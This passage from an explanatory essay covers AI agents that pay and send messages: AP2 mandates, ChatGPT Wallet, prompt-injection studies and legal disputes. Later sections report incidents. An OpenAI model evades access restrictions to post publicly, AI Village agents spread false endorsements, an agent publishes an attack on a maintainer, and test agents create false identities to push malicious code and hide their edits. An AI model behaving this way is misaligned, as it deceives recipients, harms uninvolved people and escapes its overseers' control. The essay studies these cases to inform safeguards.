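The stricter limit is much safer, but it takes her more work to set. AP2 identifies products by item code, and no code corresponds to "good wireless headphones". Somebody has to turn that phrase into a list of models before the agent starts shopping, and a user who checks three models and two shops has already done most of the work of approving a purchase. The list would also exclude a better pair that comes out on Thursday for 120 dollars. Limits work best in cases like the shoes, where the user knows exactly what she wants and is only waiting for the right price.

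Software can misread even a simple numerical limit. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for one payment in cents, but its example shows 100.50. Its example of a total budget shows 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A program that stored the headphone limit as 15,000 cents and later read it as dollars would let the agent spend up to 100 times the intended amount.

### When a limit is enough

A price limit caps the possible loss but does little to make an unwanted purchase less likely. With the figures used earlier (a 5% chance of error, a user who catches four errors in five, and 50 cents per question), asking about headphones that the shop won't take back saves

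0.05 × 0.8 × 149 = 5.96 dollars

on average, so the agent should still ask, even though the limit is in place. If the shop accepts returns and sending the pair back costs her 10 dollars in postage and time, asking saves only 40 cents, and the limit is enough.

Inattentive users have more reason to rely on limits. If the user caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, asking her to approve a purchase would be worthwhile only above about $74. She might do best to let the agent spend up to $70 per purchase on its own and ask her about anything more expensive, which would also mean fewer prompts.

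### ChatGPT Wallet asks every time

On 13 November 2026, five months after the agreement with Visa, OpenAI announced a wallet with no such limits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves with her face or fingerprint. The card network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the seller receives the real card number, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

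The wallet would show the user the wrong headphones at 149 dollars, which a price limit would allow, but she would still have to notice the mistake. The wallet could also have prevented Operator's purchase of eggs because, like a European bank's check, it doesn't rely on the AI model to ask for approval. But it protects only payments made through it. If the user's agent has access to a shop account with a saved card, as Operator did, it may be able to pay with that card, and the only safeguard would be the model's habit of asking first.

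Even after a user approves a purchase, the shop may reject the payment or run out of stock, so OpenAI tells users to look for the shop's confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by spending limit, category and period, but the first release does not include this. A category such as "electronics" would be easy to set but would exclude very little. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes more control for agents as the eventual goal. By starting with approval of each purchase, OpenAI can at least learn how often users refuse what their agents propose. Publishing that figure before agents can buy without such approval would be useful.

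### What a signed record proves

Each approval in ChatGPT Wallet leaves a record of what the user authorised. AP2's records are more detailed. In a dispute, someone can check that the two mandates and the receipts all refer to the same basket by using a hash, a short code calculated from the basket's contents. If the shop had changed the price after the user signed, the recalculated hash would no longer match.

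If the user was present, the record shows that she approved this pair at this price. If she was away, it shows that she approved the limits and that her agent chose the pair. If her limit was 150 dollars and the shop charged 900, the record would show that the companies handling her card let through a payment they should have refused. If the agent bought a permitted model for 149 dollars and she dislikes it, the record would help the shop in a dispute.

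A misunderstanding is harder to prove. The user might ask for noise-cancelling headphones, then sign a list on which the agent has put an ordinary model. None of AP2's published limits includes the sentence she typed, so she would need the log of her conversation to show what went wrong.

Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that when an agent makes a purchase, Visa will still ask whether the customer meant to buy and whether the shop processed the order properly. He acknowledged that a case is harder when both did their part and something went wrong in between. Visa is collecting more data to deal with such cases. AP2's specification leaves others to settle disputes, so even a perfect record doesn't determine who bears the loss.

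### What security researchers found

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker and rely on the limits to contain the damage. Independent work supports that caution. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of an earlier version, points out that the protocol protects what the agent carries out but does not control how it decides what to put in a mandate. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, similarly concludes that in version 0.2 a valid signature does not show that a purchase reflects the user's wishes if someone manipulated the agent before she signed.

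Other weaknesses lie in the software. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 of them in version 0.2. Most are in Google's sample code for developers, which a careful company could correct in its own product. Three are in the specification itself, including one that concerns the restriction on who may receive a payment. The study confirmed one weakness on a running system and the others by analysing code, so it doesn't show that criminals have used any of them.

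A manipulated agent could also try to use the same permission twice. Two orders at 149 dollars would cost the user 298 dollars, although each is below her limit. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, and the language model must not be able to tamper with those receipts. AP2 suggests, but does not require, that ordinary code check each order before the agent signs it. Card companies and payment processors may reject the second order, but AP2 does not require them to. For a user worried about attacks, a limit on total spending that the card company tracks is therefore safer than a maximum per order.

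### Can a shop refuse the agent?

A signed mandate shows a shop what the user has allowed, but the shop may still refuse to deal with agents. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to label Comet's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

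Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge held that Comet needed Amazon's permission, even if Amazon's customers had let it into their accounts.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August because it considered the customer, not Perplexity, to be using Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

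The judges limited their ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader rule on agents or other kinds of liability, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The ruling therefore does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere. The judges were interpreting anti-hacking laws, and nothing in the reported ruling requires Amazon to serve an agent it can recognise and block.

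Amazon says Comet creates security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says Amazon wants people to see its advertising, which an agent ignores. Both claims may be true. Other shops turn agents away by accident, because their security software treats every automated visitor as an attack or their fraud checks reject an unfamiliar kind of payment. OpenAI has published advice for shops on how to recognise legitimate agents.

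An agent can stay within its limits and still make a poor purchase because some shops block agents. If the best headphones cost 129 dollars at such a shop, the agent may buy a worse pair elsewhere for 149 dollars. The user may never learn about the better offer unless the agent tells her which shops it couldn't enter.

### Emails and contracts have no price tag

AP2's designers say their authorisation model could apply to more than payments, and they allow others to define new kinds of mandate. An email mandate might specify the permitted recipients, the maximum number of messages, the period it covers and whether the agent may attach files. The user's mail service could enforce all these limits without a language model. A maximum of 20 recipients would have stopped the party invitation that went to 500 people.

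Those numbers don't limit the damage an email can do, though. One message to one permitted colleague can reveal a salary or accept a bad offer. A payment limit of 150 dollars, by contrast, caps the direct loss from one order at that amount. Limits on email are more useful when the wording is fixed too. A dentist could let an agent send tomorrow's patients the same reminder, with only the name and time changed, because a program can check both.

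A limit on contracts would have to count everything the user might owe. The first bill for a phone contract at 30 dollars a month is within a 150-dollar limit, but a two-year contract commits the user to 720 dollars. An ordinary program could add up the payments if the seller supplied the price, length and renewal terms in a standard form. It could not easily put a value on a promise to cover the other side's legal costs, which may have no maximum. Similarly, a cap on the coffee shop's advertising spending would not prevent its agent from approving an advertisement with a false claim.

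A company could let its agent accept contracts without asking if the company's lawyers have already read the text. The agent would check that the contract's hash, a short code computed from its text, matched one on an approved list, and that the price was within a separate limit. If the other side changed a single word, the hash would no longer match and the agent would have to ask for approval.

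## Does a user's approval protect the people an agent writes to?

As with the earlier advertisement to 500 strangers, asking a user to approve an email protects the recipients only from messages she doesn't want to send. When she approves one, they spend time reading something they haven't agreed to receive.

### Why a sent message is hard to take back

A public post can spread within hours, as OpenAI found in an internal test of one of its models. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It got around restrictions on outside access and opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, on the contest's public page.

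OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it and used its method. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7. This was one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause internal use of its long-running model. The company restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it.

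In this case, the readers gained something useful, and OpenAI lost control over where its results appeared. Closing the pull request did little to help, and it would have helped no more if the model had posted a colleague's medical history.

A correction to a private email goes to the same address as the original, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message or forwarded it to people who may never see the correction.

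### Emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a nonprofit. Its agents have their own computers and email accounts and work together on goals that the operators set, usually for a week at a time. In autumn 2025, the goals included reducing global poverty as much as possible and creating a popular daily puzzle game. Agents running on four Claude models built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and later a game, and tried to promote both by email.

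*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that AI agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and declined both times. An agent told the others that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, this grew into claims that Heifer was using the tool around the world. One agent had both the rejection and the supposed endorsement in its notes but still told other charities about the endorsement. For the game, the agents invented testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent seven emails, all accurate.

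That December, the operators asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers and researchers, and verified that each email had gone out. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts but had only one confirmed warm reply, though some recipients who didn't reply may also have been pleased. These numbers are from AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). A Claude model wrote its summary of the week, which may contain mistakes.

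An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found an address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, in the public records of a software project and wrote to thank him for decades of work. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Two other prominent programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly.

The operators then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. When the agents began preparing contributions to other people's software instead, the operators also banned pull requests and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, replied to the programmer Simon Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but people had reacted more negatively than he and his colleagues had predicted.

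*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes a different rule, in force by June 2026. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to the operators, who approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated this value or ignored it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

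The AI Village's operators ask whether the recipient would want to receive a message, whereas in consumer products the user confirms that she wants to send it.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and he closed the request. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The agent published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it from the discussion on GitHub.

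The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that had also created an unwanted dating profile for Jack Luo. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The agent's personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but no instruction to attack anyone.

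Nobody can verify this account of events. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His strongest evidence is a record of GitHub activity that continued day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. That makes it likely that software was running the GitHub account, but it doesn't rule out an instruction from the operator. 404 Media is more sceptical. It calls the agent "alleged" and points out that people were behind much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

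The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly in places that linked directly to its post and not to his reply or the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and later withdrew it. So someone could read the attack or the false quotations and never see the apology or the retraction.

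When the agent told its operator about the bad reaction, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six more days. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, the account stopped posting. He also asked GitHub to keep the account's pages as a public record.

### False identities in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a more serious case in August 2026. It had given agents a security challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

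In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the investigation found no resulting real-world harm, although the maintainer presumably lost some time.

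The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. AISI says it had been unclear whether models already trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive. In some runs, a configuration error made the agent believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. It is now tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. The case shows what an agent can do in unusual conditions, but not how often an ordinary email assistant would do anything similar.

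### Honesty, accuracy and restraint

These cases involve several duties, and an agent can meet one while breaking another. The email to Pike was honest about its origin. It named an AI model as the sender and ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. It also seems to have been accurate, but Pike objected to receiving it at all.

*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) argues that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful. If that's right, the note is worthless to a reader who is told that an AI wrote it, and deceptive if the reader isn't told. No wording fixes this, so the agent shouldn't send the note.

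Impersonation goes further than leaving out a label, because it exploits the trust that recipients place in people. A maintainer may reasonably give a change more weight when three users support it, but in AISI's case all three were one program. A milder form is common in promotional email. One Village agent told the maker of a video channel that it had followed the channel "for years". In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in customised emails that make strained connections between his work and somebody's new project. He infers that people are asking agents to find hundreds of writers and email each one from the user's own account. His evidence comes from a single inbox, but it is consistent with what agents can now do easily.

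Accuracy about named people and organisations matters to them as well as to the recipient. When the agents falsely told other charities that Heifer had endorsed their tool, they used the reputation of an organisation that was not part of the conversation. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider people who are not its principals, and that has to include people a message only mentions.

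Restraint about volume is a separate duty again. A single thank-you email may be harmless, while hundreds of equally polite ones are spam.

### Which laws apply?

The law deals with these duties piece by piece. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule plainly covers a chatbot. It less clearly covers an agent that writes a single email from its user's account, because the provider could argue that the agent interacts with the user, who is the one writing to the recipient.

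The main US federal law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, covers commercial email, even a single message. It forbids false sender information and misleading subject lines, and it requires a working way to opt out. But it doesn't require recipients' prior consent, so the user with 500 strangers on her list could lawfully send them an honest advertisement and wait for them to object. The email to Pike didn't advertise anything, so most of these duties probably didn't apply to it. American law is stricter about telemarketing calls. Callers generally need prior consent to use an artificial voice, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

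Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, the person suing generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to somebody else and was at least careless about whether it was true. Calling a maintainer prejudiced is probably an opinion, but inventing facts about him could be defamation. Shambaugh says the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors of this kind.

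A program can't be careless in the legal sense, so a court would have to look at the people behind it. Rathbun's operator could argue that they neither ordered the attack nor knew about it. But the operator had told the agent to answer people in public without asking, and left the post up after learning of the reaction. Leaving it up seems to count more against the operator, because by then they knew about a specific post and could have removed it.

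The company behind the model would be harder to hold responsible. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, but that customer knew whose chatbot it was, whereas Shambaugh would first have to find out the operator's name. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents with access to real tools, treats responsibility for downstream harm as unresolved and calls on lawyers and policymakers to address it.

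### Four protections tested on the cases

The table gives judgements about whether each protection would have prevented the message or reduced the harm, because nobody reran the cases with the protections in place.

| Case | User approves each message | Label naming the AI and its operator | Limit on volume | Recipient's right to refuse agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims to charities | Only if the user checked the claims | No | Partly: fewer false emails | Only for those who had already refused |
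| Thank-you emails | Only if the user thought about the recipients | Pike's email named the model and the project | Partly: fewer emails | Only for those who had already refused |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Yes, if the operator read and rejected it | Would have shown who was responsible | No: a single post was enough | No: a refusal prompted the attack |
| False identities | Yes, if the agent had asked | No: the agent hid what it was | Probably not | No: the agent posed as people |
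| Post on public GitHub | Yes, if the agent had asked | No | No | No: the contest invites entries |

In the last three rows, where approval looks strongest, it depends each time on something that was missing. Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask. OpenAI had restricted the results to Slack, which already ruled out posting them elsewhere, and the model did so anyway. An agent that creates false identities to get its way can't be relied on to ask for permission, so a program outside the model has to hold the message until the user approves it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes sent unauthorised messages even with a written confirmation policy.

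A user who does read a message may still be unable to judge it. "Heifer International has validated our tool" looks like good news unless the screen also shows the charity's rejection. Approving a few samples and releasing the rest wouldn't have worked well either. Tekofsky found that in the puzzle-game campaign, one agent invented things from the start and the others began drifting from the facts after about five to ten emails, so a user who checked the first three might have seen the most accurate emails of the campaign.

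Labels help most after something has gone wrong. Because the email to Pike named the AI Village, Willison could trace it to its operators, who changed the agents' instructions by the next day. But the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. A label should name the person or organisation running the agent and give an address that someone reads. Shambaugh wants operators to be traceable in this way and liable for their agents, and he wants platforms to have a duty to enforce the rules. Some people have good reasons to write anonymously, so instead of requiring a public name, a platform could keep the operator's identity private and disclose it only to a court.

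A product can limit how many emails each agent sends, but that doesn't limit how many one person receives. If 1,000 users each have an agent that may write to one stranger a day, and all the agents choose the same famous programmer, he gets 1,000 emails that day. The Village's agents did converge on famous names, including Linus Torvalds, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. Only the recipient's mail service can count the total, so it is a better place for the limit.

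A right to refuse agents would be worth having, but it is hard to exercise. A recipient who opts out after the first message has still had to deal with it, and with 1,000 different senders she would have to opt out 1,000 times. A reply saying "stop" might also go unread, since Binksmith says the Village's agents often don't read incoming email. A standing notice, such as matplotlib's rule on contributions, works better because the agent can read it before writing. But it would protect people only if developers trained their agents to look for such notices and accept them, since an agent may otherwise fight a refusal, as Rathbun did.

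### Email has been automatic for decades

One objection to requiring approval for every message is that software was sending email without it long before language models. Shops send receipts, dentists send reminders, and people on holiday leave automatic replies. If an agent has to ask before telling a courier that Thursday is fine, the user may as well write the email herself. Frequent requests for approval may also make her less careful, as they seem to have done with the testers in Anthropic's study. After approving 50 emails to couriers, she might miss one that reveals a colleague's salary.

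Some recipients also welcome messages from agents. A blog post by the software company DB Pro describes two emails that agents had researched and written. The emails were short, relevant and open about their origin, and the blogger saw nothing scandalous in them. The post suggests that an agent should write only to people its owner would have contacted personally, disclose what it is, name the public source that led it to them, and stop after one message unless they reply.

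That last condition replaces a natural limit on email, the time it took to write. If a personal message takes ten minutes to write, 500 of them take more than 83 hours, so few people would try unless they really wanted to reach those 500. An agent removes nearly all of the sender's work, but the messages take just as long to read.

The objection is right about routine correspondence such as receipts, which have fixed wording and go to people who bought something. The comparison with a receipt no longer holds once an agent chooses both the recipient and the words. The AI Village distinguishes between cases by who wrote first, which would let an agent answer the courier without asking. But the attack on Shambaugh was also a response, of a kind, to something he had written. An exemption for replies should therefore cover private answers to the person who wrote, on the subject they raised, and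 exclude public posts about them. Before sending a first message to a stranger or making a public statement about a named person, an agent should ask the user and explain what the other person stands to lose.
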